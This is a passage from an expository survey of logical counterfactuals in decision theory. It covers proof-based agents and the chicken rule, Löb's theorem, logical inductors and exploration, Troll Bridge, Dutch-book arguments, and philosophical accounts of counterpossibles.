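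The chicken rule looks like an arbitrary addition, which raises the question of whether a better-designed search would make it unnecessary. Benson-Tilsen answers this for an agent that has the oracle but no chicken rule. For each action, the agent uses the oracle to check the possible payoffs in a fixed order, and keeps the first one that PA proves the action leads to. It then takes the action with the highest kept payoff. PA can always prove the true payoff of each action, and it can also reason about the agent's search order, because that order is part of the agent's code.

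Only two payoffs matter for each action, the true one and the one the agent tries first. If PA proves that the agent avoids the action, every payoff has a proof, and the agent keeps the first one it tries. Otherwise, only the true payoff has a proof.

Suppose the agent tries a payoff of 5 first for the $5 bill and a payoff of 0 first for the $10 bill. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would keep 5 for the $5 and 0 for the $10, so it would take the $5. PA can formalise this reasoning, so it proves "if it is provable that the agent won't take the $10, then the agent won't take the $10". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent won't take the $10, and so the agent takes the $5.

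Now suppose the agent first tries a payoff of 10 for the $10 bill. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would keep 10 as the payoff for that bill and take it anyway. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't apply, and the agent takes the $10.

With two actions and no ties, the agent misses the better action exactly when the first payoff it tries for that action is lower than both the true payoff of the worse action and the first payoff it tries for the worse action. Benson-Tilsen gives a rule that predicts the choice for any number of actions. If we know only the possible actions and payoffs, we can be sure the agent will choose the best action only if the first payoff it tries for every action is at least as high as any it could get. Starting with such high payoffs amounts to playing chicken, because a proof that the agent won't take an action would make that action look as good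 as possible.

The result also explains why Soares and Fallenstein have their agent search from the best outcome down. If the agent found a spurious proof that an action is excellent, it would take that action, and in a sound theory the excellent outcome would then have to follow. A spurious proof that an action is poor is more dangerous, because the agent avoids the action and so never exposes the mistake.

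The conclusion does not depend on a fixed order of search. It applies to any agent that always halts and learns about the world only by asking an oracle which payoffs its actions provably lead to. If such an agent does best in every simple world that assigns a payoff to each action, it must play chicken with each action in turn.

Benson-Tilsen is not wholly satisfied with this rule, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge on purpose and it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. Both concerns seem reasonable. The rule works by keeping the agent ignorant of its choice, so it gives one precise answer to the earlier question of what an agent must ignore about itself. But it relies on a threat that a sound theory never triggers, and it doesn't establish what would be true if the agent did something else.

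### Searching with a limit

A real agent has no oracle and can only search for proofs up to some length N, but it can still play chicken. If there were a proof within that limit that the agent won't take some action, the agent would find such a proof and take the action it ruled out. By tracing the program's run, PA could then prove that the agent took that action, which would make PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, any proof that the agent won't take some action is longer than N.

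This protects the agent from some spurious payoffs. If the honest proof and a spurious proof about the same action are both much shorter than N, we can combine them into a proof that the agent won't take that action. The combined proof would still be within the limit, and we have just ruled out any such proof. The agent should therefore use a lower limit when it looks for payoffs than when it plays chicken.

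But a spurious proof may still fit within the lower limit when the honest proof does not. Slepnev objects that the limit is a "magic constant" in the agent's code that nobody can derive from the world program alone. If the limit is too low, the agent misses the honest proofs, so whoever sets it needs to know roughly how hard the problem is.

A limit on the proof search does not block the use of Löb's theorem, as work on programs that play the prisoner's dilemma shows. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a program called FairBot, which reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If P is provable, each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so P is true. By Löb's theorem P is provable,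 and both cooperate. The theorem leads to the outcome that most people would want here, although it also leads the five-and-ten agent to take the $5.

Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends this to a FairBot that gives up after k steps. If k is too small to complete any proof, both players defect. Critch proves that they cooperate when k is large enough, though one might expect each to search up to its limit, waiting for the other to commit, and then defect. Self-fulfilling proofs therefore do not require unlimited computing power. Critch's proof uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) derives that version from a weaker assumption about how efficiently the theory can check its own proofs. It allows the length of the check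 to grow as a polynomial in the length of the original proof, whereas Critch required it to grow only in proportion.

### The same agent in provability logic

Provability logic lets researchers study these agents without following any particular search. It treats "PA proves" as an operator, □, and has Löb's theorem built in. *From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to translate a program with an oracle into a formula of this logic.

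Take a world where U() returns 10 if the agent takes action 1, and 5 otherwise. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so leads to 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Write a for "A() takes action 1" and u for "U() returns 10". The two programs become:

u ↔ a

a ↔ □(a → u)

The first line lets us replace u with a in the second, which gives a ↔ □(a → a). PA proves "if a, then a", so the right-hand side is true, and the agent takes action 1.

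A theorem of provability logic guarantees that equations like these have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, as long as the agent refers to the world only inside the □. Proof-searching agents meet this condition because they reason about the world without running it. A computer can find the solution, so we can test the agent on many small problems. When researchers programmed such a test, it contradicted a result they thought they had proved by hand. They then found an error in the proof.

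An optimality theorem also holds for Soares and Fallenstein's best-first agent in this setting. It covers decision problems that are *provably extensional*, meaning the logic proves that any two agents who take the same action get the same payoff. For each such problem, there is some true statement φ such that if the agent looks for proofs in PA together with φ, it gets the best payoff that any agent could get.

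The theorem is weaker than it may seem, because the simplest choice of φ is a list of which action leads to which payoff. Adding that list would tell the agent the consequences it was supposed to work out. A stronger version of the theorem avoids this by showing that φ can always be a statement about consistency. The most basic such statement is that PA is consistent, and harder problems may need stronger ones. Someone must still choose how strong a statement to add, and no single choice is enough for every problem.

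We can see this by constructing a problem to defeat a given agent. The world computes what that agent would do in this same problem, then gives the second-best payoff for that action and the best payoff for any other. The problem is extensional, since each action always has the same payoff, but the targeted agent gets only the second-best one. Adding a stronger φ produces a different agent that can solve this problem, but another problem can be constructed to defeat that agent.

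The theorem also excludes worlds where the outcome depends on what PA can prove about the agent's action rather than on the action itself. For example, one world might give high utility if and only if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and another if and only if PA proves that it takes action 2. An agent that always takes the right action for one of these worlds does well there, but no agent of the type that provability logic describes does well in both, even if it knows which world it is in.

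This is a serious restriction, because a predictor may well work by proof. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor fills box B if and only if she can prove in PA that the agent takes one box. The computer test showed that the agent then takes whichever action its programmer chose as the default, so its search for proofs doesn't affect the choice.

### When more computing power leaves the agent worse off

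In the *agent simulates predictor* problem, Newcomb's predictor has less computing power than the agent. She can't run A() to the end, so she reasons about it in general terms. But the agent can run her whole procedure before choosing, so it can prove what she predicted.

Once the agent has proved what is in box B, it can also prove that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor can foresee this without running A(), so she leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent couldn't work out what is in box B. If it could still prove that the prediction matches its choice, it would take one box and get $1,000,000.

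Soares and Fallenstein describe a two-player game with the same difficulty. A human and a proof-searching agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player is paid the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human doesn't know exactly how the agent works but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor, and so writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1. The agent does write 1, because any other number would earn it nothing against a 9, so it gets $1 and the human gets $9.

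Soares and Fallenstein are uncomfortable that better prediction can harm an agent. The chicken rule does not help, because the agent can prove what the human does without proving anything about its own choice. The agent then fails to account for how the human's choice depends on its own. The human would have written a lower number if A() had been a program that always demands an even split. But the agent treats the 9 as fixed because it has calculated it, much as a CDT agent treats the contents of box B as fixed.

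Logical updatelessness is the natural remedy, since the agent would choose its policy before simulating the other player. But proof search does not specify which proofs to ignore. In the discussion under Slepnev's post, one participant classed the agent-simulates-predictor problem as "unfair", along with prisoner's dilemmas between dissimilar players, and conceded that there was no good account of such problems.

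### What kind of answer a proof gives

The agent uses its proofs only to assign a payoff to each action, which gives the valuation described in the second section. A commenter under Slepnev's post noticed that the chicken rule provides more than payoffs. A sound S never proves that the agent won't take a given action, so for any action a we can add "A() = a" to S without contradiction. The enlarged theory serves as a hypothetical, and whatever it proves is what would hold if the agent took a. As the second section required, the supposition holds in this theory and does not imply everything.

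However, the hypotheticals do not treat all actions alike. In the Newcomb program, S proves that the agent takes one box unless the chicken rule applies, so adding "A() = 2" to S gives a theory that proves the rule did apply. That means S proved that the agent wouldn't take both boxes. When the agent considers two-boxing, it is therefore considering a world in which its own theory has proved a falsehood. This doesn't affect the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, but it does in other problems, including Troll Bridge, which the next section discusses.

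The commenter soon found the construction less interesting. We could get much the same result by replacing A() throughout the world program with an equivalent agent that S can't analyse. But we would first have to find every instance of A() in the world.

The method also gives poor answers about other agents. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low lead to payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and A() is a program that always returns Low. Soares and Fallenstein ask their algorithm which action would be best for A(). PA proves that A() does not return Med, so it also proves "if A() = Med, then the payoff is 3". If the algorithm considers Med before High, it recommends Med. An agent that asks about its own choice avoids this error because it acts on the answer, but A() returns Low whatever the algorithm recommends. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether the question makes sense for such a simple program, and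 ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

Finally, proof search doesn't produce probabilities, though it can handle one that is written into the world program. If a predictor is right 99% of the time, U() can return the expected payoff, and the agent would prove the same two figures that an FDT agent calculates. But suppose the agent only thinks it likely that the predictor's program computes the same function as A(), and can't prove or disprove it. The agent may then find no proof of any payoff for one of its actions, however strong its evidence. In such cases, the instruction in Slepnev's algorithm is to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". A commenter proposed counting the action as worth nothing instead. Slepnev agreed that this would work as a program but was reluctant to call its choices optimal.

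## Working out the consequences by probability

An agent that cannot prove whether a predictor's program computes A() may still think it 90% likely. It can use that estimate if it works with probabilities instead of proofs. To evaluate defecting, it asks how probable each outcome is given that A() returns "defect":

P(outcome | A() = defect) = P(outcome and A() = defect) / P(A() = defect)

On this reading, a logical counterfactual is an ordinary conditional probability. The agent never has to suppose something it knows to be impossible, because it doesn't know what A() returns until it has finished deliberating. If it is sure that its twin also runs A(), it assigns probability 1 to the twin defecting given that A() returns "defect", even if A() in fact returns "cooperate".

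The agent needs to assign probabilities to statements that arithmetic already makes true or false. But the usual axioms of probability give every logical truth probability 1, so if arithmetic counts as logic, an agent that obeyed them would be certain of its own output from the start.

### Prices for mathematical sentences

Hebbar suggested using a logical inductor to find links between logical facts. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described this algorithm, which assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, in 2016. It works like a market that opens once a day, where people trade shares in sentences such as "A() returns 'defect'". A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true, and its price that day is the sentence's probability. A separate program works through proofs and publishes the theorems it finds.

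Each trader is also a program, and follows some rule for spotting wrong prices. A market is a logical inductor if no trader that runs reasonably fast can exploit it, which means making unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents after the program had proved it. A trader could buy a share every day and gain 50 cents each time, without limit. In a logical inductor, the price must therefore approach $1.

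Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such an algorithm exists. They also proved that the price of each provable sentence approaches 1, the price of each refutable sentence approaches 0, and the prices come to obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the inductor comes to price them near 1 as they come up, often long before anyone proves them individually. These guarantees only cover the long run, so the prices on any particular day can be badly wrong.

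Demski turns this into a decision theory in the discussion under the April 2021 post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. The agent uses the inductor's prices to calculate its expected utility conditional on each action, then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

### When the agent can predict itself

An inductor also learns about the agent that uses it. Suppose the agent chooses every day between two machines, one paying $5 and the other $10, and can find out what a machine pays only by using it. Early prices happen to undervalue the better machine, so the agent uses the other one. After enough days, the inductor gives only a 0.01% chance to the agent's using the better machine, and a 0.004% chance to its using that machine and receiving $10. The rest of the 0.01% is on its using the machine and receiving nothing. The agent then calculates:

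Expected payoff from the better machine = (0.00004 / 0.0001) × $10 = $4

This is less than $5, so the agent stays with the worse machine. A trader that spots the mistake expects to gain at most 0.006 cents on a share. The agent also never uses the better machine, so it produces no new evidence about that machine.

If the agent is certain what A() returns and asks about another output, the formula divides zero by zero and is undefined. We could stipulate a value, but we would need another theory to determine which value is right. Conditional probability therefore fails in the case that made logical counterfactuals necessary.

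### Exploring on purpose

The usual fix is to make the agent try every action occasionally. Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents this as a relative of the chicken rule, under which an agent takes any action it can prove it won't take. An agent with probabilities can similarly take any action it assigns probability zero, or any action whose probability falls below some small number ε. It could also take each action at random with probability ε, which is called *ε-exploration*. With ε at 1%, the agent in the example would soon learn that the better machine pays $10.

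Exploration can be dangerous. Demski points out that an agent forced to try everything will eventually press a button that destroys the world. He would rather the agent experiment only when it expects the information to be worth the risk.

Exploration can also mislead the agent, because an action may have different consequences when the agent takes it at random. Consider repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem with a predictor who always foresees what the agent will decide but can't foresee when a random step will override the decision. If the agent normally takes both boxes, the predictor always leaves box B empty. In the rare rounds when the agent takes only box B at random, it gets nothing, so it learns that one-boxing pays $1,000 less than two-boxing.

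Now suppose the agent normally takes one box. The predictor always fills box B, so the agent gets $1,001,000 when it two-boxes at random. It learns that two-boxing pays $1,000 more and switches to it, after which box B is always empty. The agent has recorded its payoffs correctly throughout. But it wants to know what would happen if it decided differently, and its experiments show only what happens when something overrides its decision. It could condition on deliberately choosing one box, but once it has settled on two-boxing, the probability of doing so is again close to zero.

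### A prior that ignores logic

The probability of an action falls to zero because the agent learns what its own program does. Demski had earlier suggested that the agent evaluate its options using beliefs that are never updated on such facts. In *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification* (2015), he argues that an agent able to rewrite itself would choose to reason this way.

In his example, a predictor called Omega can offer Sandy a series of bets on distant digits of π. The odds favour Sandy, and neither knows the digits in advance. Omega can't force Sandy to pay, so Omega offers a bet only if she predicts that Sandy will pay after losing. Once Sandy had calculated the digit and lost, she would refuse for the same reason as the agent in logical counterfactual mugging, since paying would then bring her only a cost. Omega foresees this and never offers her a bet. Sandy would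 do better if she kept using the probabilities she had before the calculation.

The agent still has to use the mathematics it learns, so Demski treats each discovery of a contradiction as an observation. The agent chooses a policy for what to do after each possible series of discoveries, and judges the policy by a prior that covers both possible and impossible worlds. To build the prior, we form theories out of randomly chosen sentences and pretend that it is random which theories turn out to be inconsistent. In Demski's illustration, a theory has a 25% chance of being found inconsistent at the first check, and this chance halves with each later check, for a total of 50%.

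Under such a prior, "A() returns 'defect'" can keep a positive probability whatever the agent later proves. The difficulty is choosing the prior. Demski concedes that his own prior will always be a very rough approximation, and suggests that it may need further rules, such as one that makes a theory more likely to fail when a sentence is added to it.

The proposal does not determine which facts the prior should include, and that choice can change what the agent does. Suppose a predictor asks for $100 because 91 is not prime, and says that she would have paid $200 if 91 had been prime and she had expected the agent to pay. A policy of paying is worthwhile if the prior probability that 91 is prime is above one third. Of the whole numbers up to 100, 25% are prime, so an agent that knows only this should refuse. But 48% of the odd numbers up to 100 are prime, so an agent that also knows that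 91 is odd should pay. An agent that knows a little more arithmetic will conclude that 91 is not prime, so it should refuse.

### Troll Bridge

Even an agent that gives every action a positive probability can go wrong. Sam Eisenstat devised the example that shows this. Its earlier form, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, is a short program with payoffs of 10, 5 and 0. In the version that Demski describes, an agent wants to get across a river. A troll will blow up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses it "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic. The agent can also wade through the stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than being blown up:

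```
def U():
    if A() == "cross":
        return -10 if PA is inconsistent else 10
    return 0
```

We can start with an agent that searches for proofs in PA and takes the action with the highest provable payoff. If there is a tie, it stays off the bridge. PA can reason about this agent as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway.
3. Staying off the bridge provably leads to 0, so the agent must have found a proof that crossing leads to 10.
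4. PA has now proved two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross. But PA can also check the proof that the agent acted on and conclude that it does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. So if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10.

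The agent finds this proof and wades through the stream. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up. It reasons as though it could make PA inconsistent by crossing. He doesn't object to the choice to wade, since an agent that relies only on proof can't establish that PA is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

An agent that weighs probabilities ought to do better. If it thought there was a 1% chance of being blown up, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Demski therefore gives the problem to an agent that uses conditional expectations and *respects logic*, meaning that it gives probability zero to anything its logic refutes. It crosses if P(cross) = 0, following the chicken rule, and stays off if P(not cross) = 0. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher conditional expected utility and stays off the bridge in a tie. The troll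 now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because P(cross) = 0. The proof changes only slightly:

1. Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway.
3. If P(cross) were positive, the expected utility of crossing would be −10, which is below 0, and the agent would have stayed off. So P(cross) = 0, and the agent crossed because of the chicken rule.
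4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if the logic proves that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, the logic proves it.

Because the agent respects logic, its expected utility given that it crosses is exactly −10, so it stays off the bridge. Its earlier estimate of the risk makes no difference, because it now considers an explosion certain if it crosses. It would still refuse to cross if an explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001.

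### Whether the refusal is a mistake

One reader of the post thought the reasoning was sane, arguing that an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea. That amounts to proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski came to accept much of this argument for an agent that relies on proof, but he thinks it fails for one that uses probabilities, because that agent could cross as a calculated risk without having proved anything.

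Demski compares the agent to a chess player who can sacrifice her queen to force checkmate in four moves. She decides against it because she reasons that only poor players expose their queen, and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves. She has used the move as evidence about her own skill before working out where it leads. The comparison is persuasive as long as the move itself is the only evidence that she plays poorly. Demski concedes that a player with other reasons to doubt her form that day should take them into account.

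Small repairs don't help much. If we change what the agent does in a tie, we can change the troll so that it also punishes crossing in a tie. If the agent explores at random, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random, and a similar proof goes through. Demski says that even a logical inductor that explores would eventually stop choosing to cross. It might cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 on every trip, before it finds the proof. He does not give the proof for this case, so it is less certain than the others.

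An agent that learns by trial and error without using logic can avoid the trap. If it initially expects the bridge to be safe, it crosses deliberately, gets 10 and keeps crossing. The troll can make it avoid the bridge only if it begins with low expectations and crosses only at random. Demski does not count this avoidance as a real case of Troll Bridge, in which the agent refuses to cross regardless of its initial beliefs.

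The troll can exploit the chicken rule because the rule makes the agent cross for a reason other than the merits of crossing. But an agent without the rule is vulnerable to the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which Demski considers much more common.

### The betting argument

An agent could evaluate actions with a separate kind of counterfactual instead of conditional probabilities. Demski argues that if the agent's counterfactual expectation for an action differs from its conditional expectation, a bookmaker can sell it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose money. Philosophers call such a set a *Dutch book*.

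Suppose, for example, that a CDT agent faces Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor and thinks it is 50% likely to take one box. Given that it takes one box, box B is certainly full, so its conditional expectation for one-boxing is $1,000,000. Its counterfactual expectation is $500,000, because it holds the contents of the box fixed and thinks the box is 50% likely to be full.

Before the agent decides, the bookmaker offers a contract for $2. If the agent takes one box, the contract pays one ten-thousandth of the amount by which its winnings exceed $500,000, and the agent owes money if they fall short. If it takes both boxes, the contract is void. The agent uses its ordinary probabilities to value the contract:

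Value before deciding = 0.5 × ($1,000,000 − $500,000) / 10,000 = $25

The agent therefore buys the contract. While the agent is deciding how many boxes to take, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for $1. The agent now values everything by its counterfactuals. If it took one box, it would expect to win $500,000, so the contract would be worth nothing on average. If it took both, the contract would be void. It prefers to sell in both cases, so it loses $1 whatever it does.

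The argument applies to any theory that evaluates actions by counterfactuals, including logical counterfactuals. The bookmaker cannot exploit an FDT agent in this example, because both of the agent's expectations for one-boxing are $1,000,000. But in the problem where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, the bookmaker can exploit the agent if smoking is still evidence of the lesion once the agent knows its own reasons. The agent's two expectations then differ, because FDT's defenders want it to hold the lesion fixed.

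### How much the bets establish

An agent that is certain it will take both boxes would pay nothing for the contract beforehand. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, an earlier version of the argument, Demski notes that the loss is proportional to the probability of the action. The bets therefore constrain counterfactuals only where a conditional probability already exists, and they don't limit what an agent should suppose about an output it knows A() doesn't return. Demski replies that agents with limited computing power are rarely certain of their own choices, and that a decision theory should give good advice to uncertain agents.

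If the uncertainty comes only from forced exploration, the loss may not be certain. The agent sells the contract as part of its chosen action, so when a random step makes it take one box instead, it may still hold the contract and collect on it. Demski accepts that such an agent can escape the loss, but says CDT still recommended the losing trades.

An agent could also foresee that it will sell the contract at a loss and decline to buy it. This saves the dollar but doesn't remove the conflict. The agent still values the same contract at $25 before deciding and at nothing while deciding, although it has learned nothing in between. A causal decision theorist may answer that the two figures serve different purposes, one describing what the agent believes and the other helping it choose.

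The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces this method to Frank Ramsey and reports considerable debate over whether any version is convincing. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) examines a similar argument, for the principle that people should defer to their own future opinions, and finds that the sure loss appears only because the argument's proponents consider too few betting situations. That result doesn't automatically apply here, but it is a reason to ask why an agent should expect to meet this particular bookmaker.

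*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) also provides evidence against CDT, without depending on buying and reselling. It describes a single choice in which following CDT loses money on average, then extends it to a Dutch book over time. The paper is about CDT, so Demski's claim about all counterfactuals still depends on his own argument.

### Two sets of expectations

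Demski holds that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones, but also that an agent goes wrong at Troll Bridge if it calculates its counterfactual expectations from its conditional ones. He proposes that the agent keep two separate sets of expectations that agree in every real situation but can differ inside a hypothetical one.

If the agent acts on counterfactual expectations of 10 for crossing and 0 for staying off, the troll's proof fails. The proof starts from the assumption that the agent's logic proves that crossing leads to −10. Under that assumption, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing would be −10, but its counterfactual expectation would still be 10. If it crossed, it would do so because it expected crossing to be good, so the troll would have no reason to blow up the bridge. We therefore can't infer that crossing leads to −10 from the assumption that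 this is provable, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Without the proof, the conditional expectation for crossing can also be 10. The two expectations then agree, so the bookmaker can't exploit a difference between them.

Someone could design a troll that punishes any agent whose counterfactuals depart from what it can prove. Demski replies that this troll would punish every agent that doesn't reason as EDT does, while EDT itself recommends staying off the bridge. No way of reasoning would then get an agent safely across, so refusing to cross would no longer look like a mistake.

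The proposal develops Demski's view that counterfactuals are subjective, like probabilities. The probability axioms determine which sets of opinions are consistent, but not how likely rain is. Demski wants similar rules for counterfactuals. The weakest is that if B is true, and A would be true if B were true, then A is true. An agent can therefore test a counterfactual about an action by taking it.

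That rule alone is too permissive, as Demski shows with repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem in which the small box holds $1 and the large one holds $10 or nothing. Some traders in a logical inductor bet that the contents don't depend on the choice. Others, the logical traders, bet that one-boxing pays $10 and two-boxing pays $1. The agent takes one box and receives $10. If the first group dominates the market, the price for two-boxing then implies a payoff of $11, because the large box was full. The logical traders, who bet on $1, probably lose their money, because the agent never took both boxes and nobody can show that they were right.

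Demski would prefer bets that the market refunds when the agent doesn't take the action. The logical traders would then lose nothing on two-boxing and would profit whenever they were right about the action the agent took. But ordinary conditional bets would not work, because a proof that crossing leads to −10 would immediately fix their price and bring back the troll's argument. He needs a conditional bet whose price doesn't respond to such proofs, which means giving up the ratio formula even where it is well defined. He calls this a radical step, and he had not constructed such a bet when he wrote the post. The bet also would not make the agent updateless, so the hitchhiker and the blackmail letter would still need separate treatment.

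### Objections from readers

One reader asked why an agent should care about traders who could exploit it if nobody in its environment can make those trades. Demski agreed that this is a weakness, but defended the approach because it has produced many appealing principles. Another reader questioned whether the logical traders must lose in the Newcomb example, since the price of the bet on two-boxing might not move. Demski had only failed to prove that they would win, and said he would be glad to be wrong.

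The most serious objection concerns where the agent's expectation of 10 comes from. A reader pointed out that an agent could equally well start with a fixed belief that crossing leads to −10. It would then never cross, so experience would never correct the belief. Demski replies that an agent that values information will test such a belief, unless it fears a disaster. At Troll Bridge, however, the troll may punish the agent precisely for crossing only as an experiment.

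The same reader asked what would happen if the agent derived its counterfactuals by some system of reasoning X. If X resembles ordinary logic, we can design a troll that blows up the bridge when X is inconsistent, and the original proof works again with X in place of PA. Demski answered that X should be very weak, so that counterfactuals need not obey logic. He conceded that an inductor could still come to rely on something like PA in its counterfactual reasoning and so refuse to cross. He wanted to define rationality broadly enough to permit crossing, and he had no proposal for a system X that would show the troll's proof to be irrational.

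## Working out the consequences with impossible worlds and changed meanings

The agent at the troll's bridge needed to expect 10 from crossing, but it could not get this number from proofs or conditional probabilities. Philosophers who study conditionals may offer another way to get it, because they ask what makes any claim of the form "if A were the case, B would be the case" true.

A logic of conditionals determines which inferences are valid, such as whether "if P were true, Q and R would be true" implies "if P were true, Q would be true". An agent also needs to know which conditionals are true, such as whether box B would be empty if A() returned "two boxes". A logic can be correct without settling this, just as we can't work out from logic alone whether a match would light if someone struck it.

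### The closest worlds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) states the closest-worlds account of Stalnaker and Lewis in two clauses. A □→ B is true if and only if either:

1. there is no possible world where A holds, or
2. some possible world where A and B both hold is closer than any where A holds without B.

The second clause handles ordinary cases. "If I were an Olympic athlete, I would have won the race" can be true even though "If I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, I would have won the race" is false, because in the closest worlds where the speaker is an Olympic athlete, neither of her legs is broken.

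The first clause makes every conditional with an impossible antecedent true, so it gives no way to rank the actions that A() does not return.

We saw earlier that an agent who is certain she takes one box would value two-boxing at $2,002,000 on this account. An uncertain agent does little better. Let p be her probability that A() returns "one box". With probability p, every conditional about two-boxing is true because its antecedent is impossible. Otherwise, A() really does return "two boxes" and the usual payoffs apply. The same reasoning works for one-boxing, with the probabilities reversed:

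Two boxes = p × $2,002,000 + (1 − p) × $11,000

One box = (1 − p) × $2,002,000 + p × $990,000

One-boxing looks better if p is 0.5 ($1,496,000 against $1,006,500), but two-boxing looks better if p is 0.9 ($1,802,900 against $1,091,200). Under the formula, an action looks better the surer she is that she won't take it, so two-boxing comes out ahead once she is more than about 66% confident that she will take one box.

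### Williamson's defence of the result

*Vacuism* is the view that all counterpossibles are true. Williamson defends it by explaining why some counterpossibles seem false. We normally assess a conditional by supposing its antecedent and judging the consequent under that supposition. This heuristic is usually reliable, but Williamson holds that it gives wrong answers when the antecedent is impossible. For example, we accept "If whales were fish, their behaviour would be different", so we reject "If whales were fish, their behaviour would be the same". On his view both conditionals are true, and we are wrong to reject the second.

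*Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?* (2026) sets out what this would mean for philosophical method. The heuristic works quickly and without reflection, so its false results feel as intuitive as its true ones. A theory that fits all our intuitions about counterpossibles might therefore be fitting some that are mistaken. Vacuism also keeps the logic of counterfactuals strong, and Williamson relies on that logic to explain how we know what is possible or necessary.

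Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, defend the common-sense view that some counterpossibles are true and others false. Their formal model includes impossible worlds as well as possible ones. For each sentence, a relation between worlds specifies which worlds to consider when we suppose that sentence. Rohan French later answered the worry about logical strength by translating the vacuist's conditionals into a non-vacuist logic, adding the condition that the antecedent is possible. Every theorem of the vacuist logic remains a theorem after translation.

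Mathematical practice does not clearly favour either side. Huang and Wen, two logicians at Sun Yat-sen University, argue that vacuism has difficulty with proofs by contradiction because it gives no way to distinguish a substantive hypothesis from an absurd one. But in *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that mathematicians who suppose there is a largest prime accept whatever they can derive from it, including a contradiction. If an FDT agent reasoned this way, she would conclude that box B would be empty, would contain a million dollars, and would contain a round square.

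An agent may not need to know who is right about English. If Williamson is right, she could still use the results the heuristic gives under a supposition, without claiming that the corresponding conditional is true or false. If Berto and colleagues are right, some conditionals about A() may be false, but she still has to find out which. Schwarz advises dropping FDT's claims about ordinary conditionals such as "if you took one box, you would get a million". The meaning of an English sentence doesn't seem to depend on how well agents do in the long run.

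Some philosophers take a middle position. Vetter, for example, holds that counterpossibles can be false only when we read them as claims about what the evidence supports. To illustrate this kind of reading, suppose the FBI had narrowed Kennedy's possible assassins to Oswald and Jones. An investigator might later explain why she questioned Jones by saying, "If Oswald hadn't been the murderer, it would have been Jones." She is describing what the evidence supported, rather than what would have happened in Dallas. This reading suits an agent who doesn't know what A() returns, but such an agent can already use conditional probabilities. It is less clear how the reading would help an agent who knows the output.

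### Adding impossible worlds

The simplest way to avoid vacuism is to keep the rule about closest worlds and add worlds where impossible things happen. Many philosophers treat an impossible world as an abstract object, such as a set of sentences, rather than a real place. Some such sets contain "A() returns 'two boxes'", so the conditional is no longer true merely because there are no worlds to check.

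There are now too many worlds to choose from, as a few examples show:

| Impossible world | Box B | Payoff from taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Every run of A() returns "two boxes", including the predictor's | Empty | $1,000 |
| Only the agent's own run returns "two boxes" | Full | $1,001,000 |
| Every run returns "two boxes", and sums of money also come out differently | Empty | Any amount |

The agent needs an ordering to determine which of these is closest. Suppose she is certain that she takes one box, so she thinks box B is 99% likely to be full. She can use Lewis's imaging to move her probabilities to the closest worlds where A() returns "two boxes". If the closest world is one where the box keeps its contents, she calculates:

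Two boxes = 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000

This is $1,000 more than she expects from taking one box, so she takes both, as a CDT agent would. If the closest world is instead one where the predictor is right whenever it was right in the original world, she expects only $11,000 from taking both. Both orderings of worlds can obey the same logic of conditionals, but they lead to opposite choices.

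Measuring closeness by overall similarity, as Lewis proposed in 1973, seems to make the wrong world closest for FDT. Kit Fine objected to this measure with an example in which Richard Nixon has a button that would launch nuclear missiles and never presses it. If he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the launch is much more like ours than one devastated by war. In the same way, a world where box B keeps its million is more like the actual world than the one FDT needs, where the box is empty.

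Lewis replied in 1979 with a ranked list of priorities. The first is to avoid large violations of the laws of nature, and the second is to match the actual facts exactly over as much of space and time as possible. The third is to avoid small violations, and approximate similarity matters little or not at all. This ranking gives the right answer about Nixon, but the second priority favours keeping the past as it was, including what the predictor put in box B.

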